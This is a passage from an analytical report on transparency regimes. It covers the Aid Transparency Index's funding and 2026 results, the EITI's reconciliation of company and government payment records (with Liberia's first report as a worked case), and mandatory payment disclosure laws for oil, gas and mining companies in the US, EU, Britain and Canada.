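Weaver also criticises the index in her post. Many of the officials she and Honig interviewed praised it for getting donors to report on time but doubted that its criteria suited their own organisations. To satisfy the index, some had built systems that were not the most efficient way for them to be transparent, and the pressure to conform sometimes discouraged designs that would have suited their work better. She argues that Publish What You Fund's criteria not only measure transparency but also shape what donors take it to mean.

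Her larger objection is that the index measures the supply of data and not their use. She suggested adding an assessment of whether donors use open data in their own decisions and a survey asking people in recipient countries whether the data help them.

Glennie and colleagues found that even agencies in the index's top ten did not consistently work to inform people in the countries that received their aid. This is to be expected, because the index rewards donors for publishing complete files. Donors lose no points if a district official has never heard of IATI and so gets no benefit from the data.

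### Who pays the scorer

In March 2025 Publish What You Fund (2025) announced that there would be no 2026 edition of the index because it could not find $300,000 to fund it. The group's chief executive wrote in a Devex opinion piece, *The 2026 Aid Transparency Index is canceled. Here’s what it means*, that the 50 agencies in the index had reported $237 billion of spending to IATI in 2023, 92% of the total. The missing sum was about one dollar for every $790,000 of that spending. Publish What You Fund compared the index to other public goods that are hard to fund. Everyone who uses aid data benefits from the index whether or not they pay for it, so each possible funder can leave the bill to others.

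The index's scorer had never been entirely independent of the donors it scored. Governments and foundations had paid for earlier editions, and IATI supported the 2024 edition. Some of the members who fund IATI are donors in the index, and IATI's host, the UN Development Programme, scored 91.5 in 2024.

The index returned with different funding. Cavenett (2026), in *The goal is “Good”*, an interview on Publish What You Fund's website, says the group first discussed a relaunch in May 2025 and that the French Development Agency's support was pivotal. The agency was unhappy with its 2024 score of "fair". Its head of accountability, Catherine Bareyre, said the index was the only independent rating of its kind and helped the agency's reputation. She added that transparency mattered more when aid budgets were shrinking.

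Donors now pay Publish What You Fund for what it calls accreditation. Its *Aid Transparency Index 2026 Accreditation Process* sets the fee at £17,000 a year for two years, the same for every organisation. The fee covers the private first score, detailed feedback, training for up to 30 people a year and help with publicity. Organisations that score at least "fair" also get a seal to display, and the top three get special seals.

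A scorer that depends on fees from the organisations it scores has a conflict of interest. Seven organisations paying for a full two-year cycle would bring in roughly the $300,000 that was missing in 2025, so losing even a few dissatisfied customers could hurt the scorer's finances. Publish What You Fund offers six safeguards. Outside experts review the assessments, and the methods are public. Staff communicate with organisations by email during the assessment and may disclose the emails if necessary. Scorers take no part in discussions about money, at least two of them decide any contentious score, and every organisation signs the same terms.

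The group also refuses to help organisations publish or correct their data, which would mean scoring its own work. Publish What You Fund's *Aid Transparency Index verification and review process* adds some checks on the scoring. Staff recheck any indicator that has changed by more than 25% since 2024, in case the download or the test was faulty. Two researchers calculate the final scores separately and compare them. If the team cannot agree on whether a sample passes, an academic with no ties to the group or the organisations decides.

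These are sensible precautions, but the use of public data probably protects the index better than any of them. Most of the score comes from files that anyone can download, and Publish What You Fund consults on its automated tests in public, so an outsider who suspected favouritism could check much of the result. The weak spots are staff judgements on samples and websites, because Publish What You Fund chooses the reviewers and settles most disputes itself.

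Selling feedback can also skew the scores without any favouritism. Publish What You Fund scored the major bilateral donors (national governments' own aid agencies and ministries) from the 2024 edition whether they paid or not, so they could not avoid a bad score by declining to pay. Those that did not pay faced the same tests and could still respond to researchers' findings about their websites, but they had no practice round and no detailed feedback. In each of the two previous editions, scores had risen by about six points during that process. The group warned before the results came out that the scores of paying and non-paying organisations might diverge for this reason. A difference of a few points in the 2026 ranking may partly reflect who paid for feedback.

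Publish What You Fund also let organisations taking part for the first time choose, after seeing their final scores, whether to appear in the ranking. This brings back the selection that the original index had avoided, since newcomers will want to publish only good scores. The index still names unranked organisations and describes their results in words, so a suspicious reader can guess why they are unranked. Publish What You Fund defends the option as a one-time chance to improve without public pressure. That is reasonable for an organisation that would otherwise have stayed away, but the published scores will make newcomers as a group look better than they are.

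### The 2026 results

Publish What You Fund launched the new edition, which ranks 33 organisations instead of 50, in London on 4 November 2026. allAfrica's *African Development Bank's Sovereign Portfolio Tops World Transparency Ranking* (2026), a press release from the winning bank, gives the top scores. *Donors promise new partnerships; their data says otherwise* (Forster, 2026), by Publish What You Fund's chief executive, gives the scores of the three largest donors.

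| Organisation | 2024 | 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| African Development Bank (lending to governments) | 98.8 | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| Inter-American Development Bank | 96.3 | 97.1 | +0.8 |
| World Bank, International Development Association | 92.2 | 97.1 | +4.9 |
| Britain, foreign ministry | 82.9 | 69.0 | −13.9 |
| Germany, development ministry and its agency GIZ | 75.2 | 59.7 | −15.5 |
| United States, State Department | 48.6 | 42.6 | −6.0 |

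Twenty of the 33 donors scored "good" or "very good". Spain's aid agency gained 57.7 points, the largest rise in the index's history, though much of that must have come from publishing again after the pause that had sharply lowered its 2024 score.

Among organisations in both editions, the average score barely changed, from 62.7 in 2024 to 62.1. The 2024 average for all organisations was 64.4, so those that left had scored higher, on average, than those that stayed. They include the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency that came third in 2024 with 93.0. There is therefore no sign that the new fee drove out mainly the worst publishers.

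However, the average gives every organisation the same weight, although Germany, the United States and Britain together provided more than 40% of official aid in 2025. The table also understates the change for the United States, because the State Department is now the only American agency in the index and its score is 23.5 points below USAID's 2024 score.

The feedback process had typically added six points, so missing it could explain a fall as small as the State Department's, if the department did not pay and so received no feedback. The German and British falls were too large to explain this way. Britain lost more than the 11 points it had gained by 2024, which suggests that the public target did not protect the improvement once the government had met it.

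The State Department and the British foreign ministry also took over work that separate aid bodies used to do. Honig and Weaver had found that independent aid agencies responded more strongly to the index, and the two cases fit that finding. But Britain's ministry reached "very good" four years after its merger, so an agency's place in government does not determine its score.

Forster found that the three donors' gaps were mostly in forward-looking budgets, strategies and objectives. Britain did not publish full future budgets for the countries where it works, and the State Department's project data left out budgets and objectives. Readers can still see much of what these donors spent, but less of what they intend to spend. Forster accepts that budget cuts make plans less certain, but argues that donors still know what they currently intend to spend and can publish corrections when their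 plans change. Finance ministries in recipient countries had asked for this forward-looking information, which was already among the weakest parts of IATI's data before the cuts began.

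## The Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative: checking two sets of accounts

Publish What You Fund's tests can show whether a payment record has a date, an amount and a receiver, but not whether the amount is correct. Checking the amount requires comparing the payer's record with the receiver's, which accountants call reconciliation. The EITI built a disclosure system around reconciling the payments that oil, gas and mining companies make to governments.

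The founders of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI) were worried about the "resource curse", the tendency of many countries with oil or minerals to stay poor and corrupt. If the public could see what companies paid and what the treasury received, officials would find it harder to pocket the difference. Governments, companies and campaign groups agreed the founding principles at a London conference in 2003. By 2023 nearly 60 countries were taking part (EITI, 2023).

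### How a country reports

A government joins the initiative voluntarily and sets up a multi-stakeholder group, a national committee of officials, companies and civil society organisations. The group decides which taxes and fees to cover and which payments are too small to matter. Companies then report what they paid, and state agencies report what they received. An independent administrator, usually an accounting firm, compares the figures line by line and asks both sides for their records where they differ. The administrator then reports the results and recommends improvements in record-keeping.

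In Britain, a company reports a tax once its payments pass £86,000 in a year, and the administrator follows up any difference between the company's and the government's figures above £10,000 or 1%, whichever is lower, according to UK EITI's *Approach and Methodology for Payments Report for 2024*.

An international board with members from governments, companies and civil society writes the rules, which have been known since 2013 as the EITI Standard. The EITI also assesses how well each country follows them, in a process called validation.

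### Liberia's first report

Liberia's fourteen-year civil war ended in 2003. Its timber, diamonds and iron ore had been the source of much of its corruption. The country's first EITI report covers the year to June 2008. *Final Report of the Administrators of the First LEITI Reconciliation* (Crane, White and colleagues, 2009) lists the administrators' corrections, so a reader can trace the gap between the two sets of accounts from start to finish.

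Liberia's comparison of company and government accounts began without a list of companies. Seventeen companies returned forms around the deadline, but the government had recorded receipts from 42. Liberia's EITI secretariat named 19 companies that had not reported in newspapers and on the radio, and gave them two working days to do so. Eight more companies then reported. The final comparison covered 30 companies and four state bodies.

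The administrators had planned to send each side the other's figures, but they found so many differences that they asked for supporting records instead. They did not tell either side which figure they were trying to match, so neither side could settle a difference by copying the other's number.

On the first forms, the companies had paid about $1.5 million more than the state bodies had received. These corrections, in US dollars, closed nearly all of the gap:

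| | Companies paid | State received |
|---|---|---|
| First forms | 30,505,604 | 28,992,655 |
| Paid to organisations outside the four state bodies | −530,309 | |
| Owed but not yet paid | −342,298 | |
| Counted twice | −150,000 | −192,079 |
| Outside the year | −86,550 | −166,045 |
| Left off the form by mistake | +58,215 | +200,583 |
| Receipts from the national oil company, missing at first | | +678,732 |
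| Receipts from companies the ministry had missed or misnamed | | +177,925 |
| Other corrections by the ministry and administrators | | −244,432 |
| Final figures | 29,454,662 | 29,447,339 |

The companies' largest error was including payments that never went to the four state bodies, such as money for community works. The finance ministry had left out what the national oil company paid it. The ministry's database also contributed to the discrepancies, because a search by company name missed any entry with a stray space, and one company appeared under five spellings. Some companies had forgotten their tax numbers and taken out new ones.

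The final gap was $7,323, or 0.02% of the total, but that figure understates the differences because those in opposite directions cancel out. Some companies reported a combined $355,221 more than the government did, and others a combined $347,898 less. The unexplained differences totaled about $703,000, or 2.4% of the total. Only eleven of the thirty companies' figures matched the government's exactly. The comparison also left out $382,235 that the ministry had received from companies that did not report in time.

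One of the unexplained differences was due to fraud. Amlib United Minerals reported paying $361,448, but the government had received only $198,452. The company had apparently bought cheques from its bank to pay its taxes, and the ministry said they had never arrived. *Addressing the roots of Liberia's conflict through the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (Rich and Warner, 2012) reports that Amlib traced the loss to fraud inside the company, paid the government and took legal action. Rich was deputy head of the EITI's international secretariat and Warner had run Liberia's, so they had a reason to present the case as a success. Still, the fraud was discovered only because someone compared the two records. According to an EITI notice, Liberia's secretariat advertised in late 2009 for a firm to investigate the remaining differences.

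A 2009 law then made reporting compulsory for Liberia's agencies and extractive companies and opened their contracts to the public. In the second report, the initial forms from companies and agencies differed by $17.9 million, much more than before, partly because the report covered more companies and sectors. The administrator reduced the gap to about $145,000, or 0.4%. The secretariat fined the companies that had not reported.

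### What matching accounts can miss

Reconciliation finds only differences between the two sets of accounts. If a company pays a bribe and neither the company nor the government records it, the accounts still agree. Crane and colleagues warned that even a detailed investigation of every company's books might not find such payments. Matching accounts also don't show that the company paid as much as it owed.

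The records themselves may be unreliable. In Guyana's report for 2022, government agencies recorded G$13.2 billion (Guyana dollars) from mining. The companies' figures left out 40% of this, mainly because some companies had not sent in their forms. Stabroek News (2025), a Guyanese newspaper, also reported that the state geology and mines commission was last audited in 2016. The administrator warned that unaudited records gave less assurance that the government's figures were right.

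Gaps between company and government figures can shrink quickly once people look for receipts. In the Philippines, companies reported paying 53.66 billion pesos in 2012, while the government reported receiving 50.79 billion. The administrator thought different accounting rules might explain part of the 2.87 billion peso gap, according to Bantay Kita's *PH-EITI launches first country report*. Two months later, the unexplained amount had fallen to 58.2 million pesos, most of it at one agency, the National Commission on Indigenous Peoples, according to Rappler's *Discrepancy in revenue from extraction firms less than 1%*.

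The EITI does not fail countries for having gaps between the two sets of accounts. Nigeria counted as compliant although its report for 2005 left over $800 million unexplained. A post on the EITI blog defends the rule, which requires countries only to identify gaps, explain them where possible and recommend remedies. Mongolia's first report had a gap of 20%, which better accounting then reduced every year. The rule makes sense because a country that lost its standing for reporting a gap would have a reason to hide the next one. But a reader who sees the word "compliant" may well think all the money is accounted for. The EITI later changed its grades, partly to avoid such misunderstandings.

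UK EITI (2025) compared company and government records of £5.23 billion in payments for 2024 and found an unexplained difference of £31. British law keeps tax records confidential, so companies take part voluntarily and sign a waiver that lets the tax authority share their figures. Eight of the 47 oil and gas companies and twelve of the 27 mining and quarrying companies that received forms declined to take part. They made up more than a quarter of the companies but only 1.4% of the money, and coverage by value was 97.1%. The tax authority could publish the payments of companies that declined only as part of a total, without names.

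### Changes of design

Each revision of the rules addressed a fault in the reports. Early reports could give one total for all companies and another for the government, so readers could not tell where a gap between the two came from. The 2013 Standard required figures for each company and each type of payment, along with background on licences, production and state-owned companies, so the reports now described the industry rather than only comparing two totals.

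For financial years ending on or after 31 December 2018, reports must also separate payments by project, according to EITI's *Guidance note 29*. People who live near a mine want to know what that mine pays. Some government agencies expected project reporting to be easier than reporting totals, because they already charged companies by project. In Britain, however, many companies pay one oil tax for several fields at once, and the tax authority has to split the payment.

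A reader who sees that a company paid a $1 million royalty can't tell whether it paid the full amount due without seeing the contract. In 2019 the EITI board therefore required governments to publish new contracts, starting with those signed or amended in 2021. It also defined a project by its contract, according to *Contract, Environment, Gender, Project and Commodity Sales Data Among New Disclosure Requirements*, by the Natural Resource Governance Institute, a research and advocacy group. Readers can then compare what a company paid with what it had agreed to pay.

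Officials can also profit through a hidden stake in a company, which comparing payments would not reveal. Since 2020 the EITI has expected countries to disclose companies' real owners. The 2023 Standard adds the legal owners, who hold the shares on paper, and encourages companies to disclose every link between the two. Open Ownership, which campaigns for ownership transparency, explains in *2023 EITI Standard* that investigators needed the whole chain of ownership in several corruption cases it has documented.

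The 2023 Standard also encourages, but does not require, companies to disclose how much they sold from each project and at what value. When British officials asked industry colleagues about this, they replied that companies were very unlikely to agree because the figures were commercially sensitive (UK EITI 2024, meeting note). Aid donors had similarly left IATI's optional fields blank.

The data in new reports were also two years old on average, according to *From Reporting to Reform* (Westenberg and George-Wagner, 2015). Most of the delay came before anyone compared the figures, because national groups waited about 14 months after the end of the financial year to start hiring an administrator. The report then took about ten months.

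The EITI responded by having governments and companies publish the data themselves as part of their normal work, instead of collecting them once a year for a report. This changes the administrator's role. EITI's *Bridging the Gap* questioned the value of repeating the same reconciliation every year and noted that many people mistook it for an audit. By 2019 the options under discussion, set out in a review by EITI (2019), included relying on government figures alone, with no reconciliation. According to the German secretariat, D-EITI (2024), Germany tried a middle course from 2020, checking payments according to the risk of error, and the international board has since made this a standard procedure. Draft terms from EITI (2024) let each national group choose from a list of checks, depending on the quality of the country's existing audits.

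Britain is an example of why the change was attractive. Its administrator has not matched petroleum licence fees since 2022, because earlier rounds had found no significant differences. But in a country like Guyana, the comparison still exposes missing forms and poor records, and government figures published at source would be no better than the accounts behind them. Letting national groups choose among checks works if they choose one that suits their records. A group could also choose the lightest check to avoid work, which would leave outsiders with only one set of accounts.

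Publishing at source has not solved the problem of old data. In September 2026, the EITI was still updating the files in its open database for Cameroon's 2018 figures and the Democratic Republic of Congo's 2020 and 2021 figures. But the British report for 2024 came out in November 2025. The EITI board plans to approve the next revision of the Standard in late 2028.

### Validation and its penalties

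Validation originally determined only whether a country was compliant. It now produces a score out of 100 that covers the data, how well the national group works and what its reports achieve. In 2022 Guyana scored 60 for stakeholder engagement, 53.5 for transparency and 42 for outcomes and impact. The board attributed the last score partly to a failure to follow up on recommendations. Liberia did better in July 2026, with 80 points overall and a rating of "very good", according to allAfrica's *Liberia Earns 'Very Good' Eiti Rating* (2026).

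A revised validation model with six grades came into force in July 2025. Countries undergo validation every two to four years. A "poor" score can lead to temporary suspension and a "very poor" one to removal, according to THISDAY's *Nigeria Risks EITI Sanction as Board Declines 12-month Validation Extension Request* (2026). Nigeria had asked for the 12-month extension because a report it considered essential to its case would not be ready until October 2026.

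The board suspends countries for late reports too. A dispute between Guyana's national coordinator and members of its national group over the administrator's instructions delayed the country's report for 2020. The board suspended Guyana, then restored its membership after the report came out in July 2023. Suspension evidently works on a government that wants to remain a member, but in Guyana it was more effective at getting a report published than at bringing about reform. The country's next report found that officials had not fully carried out any of the seven earlier sets of recommendations.

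### Evidence on effects

By early 2017 researchers and consultants had produced 50 evaluations of the EITI. *Has the EITI been successful?*, a review published by the Norwegian research institute CMI for its U4 anti-corruption centre, sorted their findings by eleven goals. The EITI had done best at spreading the idea that governments should publish resource revenues, and at recruiting countries and setting up national groups. It had also been fairly successful in getting countries to report on time. There was little systematic evidence that it had improved public debate or raised living standards.

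Rustad, Le Billon and Lujala, in *Has the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative been a success?*, used the same eleven goals and came to the same conclusions, so the two papers are best read as one assessment. Rustad and colleagues call the effect on development an open question and think many evaluations asked too much of the EITI. That criticism is fair, since a report on mining revenue cannot reduce poverty unless a government then collects more money or spends it better. But they also note that the EITI's secretariat had been reluctant to say how transparency was supposed to lead to those results, which makes the initiative hard to test.

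The 50 studies vary in quality, many cover only the early years, and CMI advises caution with the count of successes. Its firmest finding on economic outcomes is that members received more foreign investment and aid after joining.

The EITI later commissioned a broader evaluation, Voconiq and Square Circle's *Independent Evaluation of the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative* (2022), which used ten country case studies, expert interviews, a survey of EITI insiders and surveys of citizens in Colombia, Indonesia and Nigeria. It found that the EITI had increased transparency and given civil society more room to participate, mostly at national level. Improvements in how countries governed the industry were less consistent, and there was less evidence that companies had changed how they worked. Interviewees credited the EITI with strengthening the norm against corruption, but the evaluators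 found few cases in which a report had explicitly revealed it.

Much of this evidence is the opinion of people involved in the EITI, who may overrate it. The citizen surveys help correct for this. Citizens cared most about safety, local jobs and the social and environmental effects of mining, and gave fairly low priority to financial transparency and company ownership. In some places, local officials, companies and civil society groups had never heard of the EITI. The evaluators also found few private lenders or investors who considered EITI membership in their decisions, which weakens the idea that joining itself attracts investment.

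Some interviewees thought the Standard had grown faster than countries' ability to use the data. Others said validation had become so complex that it took resources away from reform. Each added requirement addressed a real fault, but the same small national offices had to meet all of them.

### Why the studies of corruption disagree

The EITI's original purpose was to reduce corruption, and studies disagree about whether it has done so. The economist Paul Fenton Villar measured corruption with the Bayesian Corruption Indicator, which combines many surveys and ratings into one score for each country and year. He found that scores improved in EITI countries, most clearly in those that had become fully compliant. CMI's review was less favourable. Some studies found an improvement in particular settings, such as countries with a strong civil society, but there was little evidence of a general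 reduction in corruption.

The main difficulty is that governments choose whether to join. Suppose that reforming governments improve their corruption score by 10 points over a decade whether or not they join, and that other governments do not improve at all. If 60% of joiners and 20% of non-joiners are reformers, joiners gain 6 points on average and non-joiners gain 2. A simple comparison would then show a 4-point benefit from joining even if the EITI had no effect. If 90% of the countries that reach full compliance are reformers, those countries have the largest average gain, at 9 points. Either a real effect or selection alone could therefore produce the pattern Fenton Villar found.

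Comparing each country with its own past controls for fixed differences, such as geography or colonial history, but not for a change of government that leads a country both to join and to reform. Liberia, for example, took up the EITI in earnest under Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, who had become president promising to clean up the same industries. Selection can also hide a real effect. CMI reports that some evaluations found governments joining mainly under outside pressure, for instance from aid donors, and then delaying the work. Such countries would lower the average even if the EITI helped those that took it seriously.

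Researchers also choose different starting dates. A study may count a country from the year it announced its intention to join, the year it became a candidate or the year it passed validation, and these can be several years apart. Early studies covered short periods, which left little time for any effect to appear.

National corruption ratings cover the police, courts and customs as well as mines, so even a large change in the mining ministry may barely show. They also rest heavily on perceptions, which disclosure can raise or lower. Joining a transparency initiative may make a government look cleaner than it is, while exposing a theft may make it look worse. According to the EITI's blog post, Kenyan newspapers once ran so many corruption stories that people thought the previous regime had been cleaner, when the press had simply begun to report corruption.

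CMI recommends measuring corruption in the resource industries themselves and using randomised trials where possible. Researchers cannot randomly assign countries to join the EITI, but they could randomly choose which districts receive the figures for their local mine. Such a trial would test whether people use the information, but not whether EITI membership restrains ministers.

### Civil society and the countries that leave

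A national group can check a government only if its civil society members are free to object. *Protecting the Cornerstone* (2015), a study by the American non-profit MSI Integrity, found widespread weaknesses in how the EITI's national groups were run, including how they chose members. MSI Integrity's later study of international multi-stakeholder initiatives, *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), concluded that they were poor tools for holding companies to account. That conclusion mostly concerns human rights and covers much more than the EITI, but CMI's review also found that civil society was badly represented in many national groups and had limited power over the other members.

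Under the EITI's 2025 rules, the board suspends any country that scores "poor" or "very poor" on stakeholder engagement. A country that scores "limited" gets a list of corrections with a deadline, which the EITI describes as faster than waiting for the next full validation. But a government can respond to suspension by leaving. Azerbaijan, which in 2009 became the first country to reach compliance, withdrew after the board suspended it in March 2017 over restrictions on civil society.

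The United States withdrew as an implementing country later that year. The government said that the EITI did not fully account for American law, which keeps company tax returns confidential. Many companies had declined to disclose their income taxes voluntarily. Britain had solved a similar problem by having companies sign waivers, but that works only when companies are willing. The United States said it would remain a supporting country, a status for governments that back the EITI without having to publish their own data.

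Large companies can support the EITI too. In a letter to the American securities regulator, EITI (2020) listed the benefits for companies as better community relations, risk management and reputation. Chevron nevertheless ended its support in 2023. A company that leaves must still report in countries whose laws require it, as Liberia's does, but in a voluntary system like Britain's it can decline. Governments have also passed payment disclosure laws for extractive companies that do not depend on the EITI.

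Burkina Faso is the most recent country to leave. Its government announced on 3 December 2026 that it was withdrawing and setting up its own oversight body (Cassels 2026, *Burkina Faso withdraws from EITI, creates its own oversight body*). A national body could still compare company and government records, but the EITI's board would no longer assess whether it did so properly or whether civil society could take part.

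## Payment disclosure laws for oil, gas and mining companies

The EITI covers a country only while its government chooses to take part. A payment disclosure law instead applies to oil, gas and mining companies that are based or sell shares in the country that passed it. These companies must publish what they pay to every government, including those outside the EITI. The United States passed the first such law in 2010, and the European Union and Canada soon followed.

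In *Voluntary, Self-Regulatory and Mandatory Disclosure of Oil and Gas Company Payments*, Healy and Serafeim found very few voluntary disclosures of these payments in their sample. They concluded that companies and their investors expected disclosure to have private costs.

### Fourteen years to the first American report

Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform law, directed the stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), to write a rule requiring oil, gas and mining companies to report their payments to governments every year, for each project. Senator Richard Lugar, one of the sponsors, wanted citizens to be able to hold their governments to account for the money they received from natural resources.

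According to the SEC's *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* (2021), the SEC adopted a payment disclosure rule in August 2012, the oil industry's trade association sued, and a federal court struck the rule down in July 2013. The court found that the SEC had wrongly read the law as compelling it to make each company's report public, and had given arbitrary reasons for refusing an exemption where a foreign government forbids disclosure. The SEC adopted a second rule in June 2016, but Congress repealed it in February 2017, before any company had reported.

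Congress left section 1504 in place, so the SEC still had to write a rule. But Congress had repealed the earlier rule under the Congressional Review Act, which forbids an agency to reissue a rule in "substantially the same form". The SEC decided that it had to change a central feature of the rule, either by publishing the payments without companies' names, as the industry had suggested, or by defining a project more broadly. It chose the broader definition because anonymous figures would have defeated more of the law's purpose.

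The 2016 rule defined a project as the activities under one contract, licence or similar agreement, and let companies combine only closely related agreements. Under the new rule, a project is all of a company's operations of one type, for one resource, in one major region such as a state or province. Suppose a company holds three unconnected oil licences in a province and pays royalties of $2 million, $5 million and $13 million. It would have reported all three figures under the 2016 rule, but can now report just the total of $20 million. If it owed $4 million on the first licence, a reader with the contract could have spotted the shortfall from the three figures but not from the total. Lee (2020), an SEC commissioner who opposed the final rule, argued that merging payments would hide information crucial to fighting corruption.

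The rule took effect in March 2021, and most companies had to file their first reports by 26 September 2024, according to Covington's *First Resource Extraction Payment Disclosures Due by September 26, 2024* (2024). By then, the European and Canadian laws had been in force for years. *Victims of their own success abroad?*, an academic article on the 2017 repeal, examines how other countries' adoption of the American idea softened the repeal's effects. Companies with European or Canadian listings or subsidiaries often had to report there anyway.

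### What each law requires

The EU set its rules in the 2013 Accounting Directive and a companion directive for listed companies. Britain put them into national law in December 2014, a year ahead of other member states, and kept them after leaving the EU. Canada's Extractive Sector Transparency Measures Act (ESTMA) came into force in June 2015.

| | EU | Britain | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
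| Who reports | Large companies, including private ones, and listed companies | The same | Listed companies, and large private ones with business in Canada | Companies that file annual reports with the SEC, except smaller and recently listed ones |
| Payment threshold | €100,000 | £86,000 | C$100,000 | $100,000 |
| Project | One contract or licence, or several closely linked ones | The same | The same | One resource, one type of operation, one state or province |
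| Format | Each country decides | Electronic data file | Government template | XBRL, a tagged data format |
| Where to find reports | National registers | Companies House, the company register | Each company's website | EDGAR, the SEC's public database |
| Penalty | Each country decides | Fines; failure to file is an offence | Fine of up to C$250,000 | General anti-fraud rules |

The EU and British rules also cover the logging of primary forests. All the regimes cover taxes, royalties, licence fees, bonuses, the government's share of production, certain dividends and payments for infrastructure, and the American rule adds some community and social payments. A company reports a payment, or a series of related payments, once it reaches the threshold. Britain's EITI administrator uses the same threshold as the British rules, according to EITI.

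To avoid duplicate work, Canada and the United States accept reports that companies have prepared under some other countries' laws. The American rule exempts smaller companies unless they must already report under one of those laws.

### What compulsion fixed

Mandatory disclosure greatly improved coverage. Companies have disclosed more than $1 trillion of payments in 134 countries under the Canadian act, according to the *Red Tape Review* (2025) by Natural Resources Canada, which administers the act. That is more than twice the number of countries that take part in the EITI.

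Reports also became regular. Paramount Resources, a Canadian oil and gas producer, has posted one for every year from 2016 to 2025. An EITI report can be delayed while a national committee hires an administrator, but a company must file by a fixed date, which in the United States is 270 days after its financial year ends.

The laws still do not cover some important companies. The American law applies only to companies that file reports with the SEC, so it may not cover a private company. A state-owned company from China or Russia does not have to report if it has no listing or large business in a country with a disclosure law.

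Each report also contains only the company's record of its payments. Reconciling those payments requires the government's record, which many of the 134 countries do not publish through the EITI.

### What it left unfixed

The 2014 British regulations require companies to send their reports to one place, and the Companies House guidance describes an online service for filing them. In Canada, companies post reports on their own websites, often as PDFs, which software cannot easily read. Anyone who wants to know what all companies paid to one government has to search company websites, several national registers and the SEC's database, and then convert the currencies and financial years. Companies also name their own projects, so two partners in an oil field may report it under different names, with no shared identifier to connect them. The lack of shared identifiers also makes aid hard to trace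 in IATI.

American reports are easier to process than those from the EU, Britain and Canada. *Upcoming Form SD Filings* (2024) reminded companies that they had to tag their figures in XBRL. The tags identify the type of payment, currency, period, government and project, so software can combine thousands of entries. But the United States defines a project more broadly than the others do, which limits what anyone can learn from the combined data.

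Enforcement is weak. Natural Resources Canada admits that it lacked the tools to verify compliance effectively, and companies complained that the department's requirements were unclear. The Canadian act provides for a fine if a company fails to report or knowingly makes false statements, according to Goodmans' *A Practical Guide to Reporting under the Extractive Sector Transparency Measures Act*. But the fine of C$250,000 is trivial for a large oil company, and the regulator will find few false reports if it cannot check them.

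American companies "furnish" the reports to the SEC instead of "filing" them, so they avoid securities law's special liability for false statements in filed documents. The rules against fraud and evasion still apply. Late reporting also has few consequences. Mondaq's *Down to the Wire* says that companies do not lose the right to use a simplified form for selling new securities if they miss the deadline.

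### Building one database

The American law requires the SEC to publish a compilation of the reports online if practicable, but does not define "compilation". Outside groups did much of the compiling for the other regimes. The Natural Resource Governance Institute built ResourceProjects.org, a free website that brought company reports from several countries into one searchable database. This required extracting figures from PDFs and matching the names of companies, projects and government agencies. A common format and identifiers would have avoided most of that work.

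Campaigners are the best-documented users of the payment reports. Global Witness, which investigates corruption in the resource industries, wrote a handbook on finding signs of underpayment in the reports and trained journalists and activists in several countries. This is better evidence of an effort to create users than of widespread use. But a company that expects a hostile expert to read its report may change its behaviour before anyone reads it, as American manufacturers did when they had to declare toxic releases.

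### What happened to payments and investment

Rauter (2020), in *The Effect of Mandatory Extraction Payment Disclosures*, tested whether the European and Canadian laws changed how companies behaved abroad. The laws took effect at different times between 2014 and 2017 and covered some companies but not their competitors, so he could compare changes in covered companies with changes over the same period in companies that did not have to report. Because the company reports did not exist before the laws, he took payment data from EITI countries' reports, which cover years before and after.

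Payments by the disclosing companies rose by about 12% relative to their competitors'. The increase was larger among companies that campaigners had targeted or newspapers often covered, in more corrupt host countries, and where companies were more exposed to payments set at officials' discretion. Rauter concludes that companies feared looking exploitative. The pattern fits that explanation, since a general change in taxes or prices would not obviously affect well-known companies more than obscure ones.

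The disclosing companies also cut new investment by 28% relative to competitors. In African auctions for oil and gas licences, they bid and won less often. After the laws took effect, average output per well fell by about 3.5 percentage points on licences that went to non-disclosing companies, relative to licences that went to disclosing ones. Host countries therefore collected more from the disclosing companies but lost some of those companies' investment to less productive competitors.

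The 28% estimate measures a shift in investment between companies and does not by itself show how much investment a host country lost. Non-disclosing companies increased their investment while disclosing companies cut theirs, so a project that moved from one group to the other counts twice in the gap. For example, if two groups each invest $100 million and projects worth $16 million move from one to the other, the groups then invest $84 million and $116 million. The gap is about 28%, but total investment has not changed.

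The payment data come only from countries that chose to join the EITI, and these countries may be better at collecting revenue than others. The data give one total for each company in each country and year, so the study cannot isolate the effect of project-level detail. It also does not measure the amount of bribery, although the larger response in corrupt countries suggests that disclosure made some bribes riskier.

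Oil prices also collapsed in late 2014, around the time of the first laws. European and Canadian companies may have cut investment for reasons unrelated to the laws, though their investment and the comparison group's had followed almost identical trends beforehand. This is still much stronger evidence of an effect on company behaviour than the interviews and country comparisons available for IATI and the EITI.

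### Cost, competition and secrecy

Opponents of the 2016 American rule argued that it would be expensive. Representative Jeb Hensarling told the House that by the SEC's estimate, annual compliance costs could reach $591 million, enough to put 10,000 jobs at risk. By 2020 the SEC accepted that experience abroad suggested lower costs and less competitive harm than it had projected. But it said it still could not bring back the 2016 rule, because Congress had forbidden a substantially similar one regardless of cost.

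The industry also feared losing business to rivals that did not have to report, especially Chinese and Russian state-owned companies. *The Reports on Payments to Governments Regulations 2014 Post Implementation Review* (2018), by Britain's business ministry, BEIS, found that reporting did not harm companies' business interests or their relationships with governments, and recommended keeping the rules. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK*, this finding refuted claims by Exxon and Chevron.

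Rauter's results suggest that the industry's concern about competition had some basis. The British review may have missed the effect because it came out only about two years after the first reports, and licences that companies chose not to bid for are easy to overlook. But Rauter attributes the disadvantage to the laws' uneven coverage, not to disclosure itself. The French oil company Total drew the same conclusion in 2020, when it asked the SEC to impose equal requirements on American companies. Wider coverage would remove part of the disadvantage, though it would not reach state-owned companies outside Western markets.

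The industry's third objection, which helped it win in court, was that a company cannot obey both an American disclosure rule and a foreign law that forbids disclosure. The current American rule exempts payments that a foreign law or an older contract prevents a company from disclosing. The EU and Canadian laws have no such general exemption. An exemption spares companies from having to break one law or the other, but it also lets a government keep payments secret by passing a law, and that government's citizens may need the information most.

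### Where the laws stand in 2026

The American rule is still in force. *Resource Extraction Issuer Disclosure* (2024) reported that the SEC had kept a possible revision on its agenda under the Biden administration, but the SEC never adopted one. The second reports were due on 29 September 2025 (Tucker and Holmes, 2025, *Reminder for Resource Extraction Issuers*) and the third on 28 September 2026.

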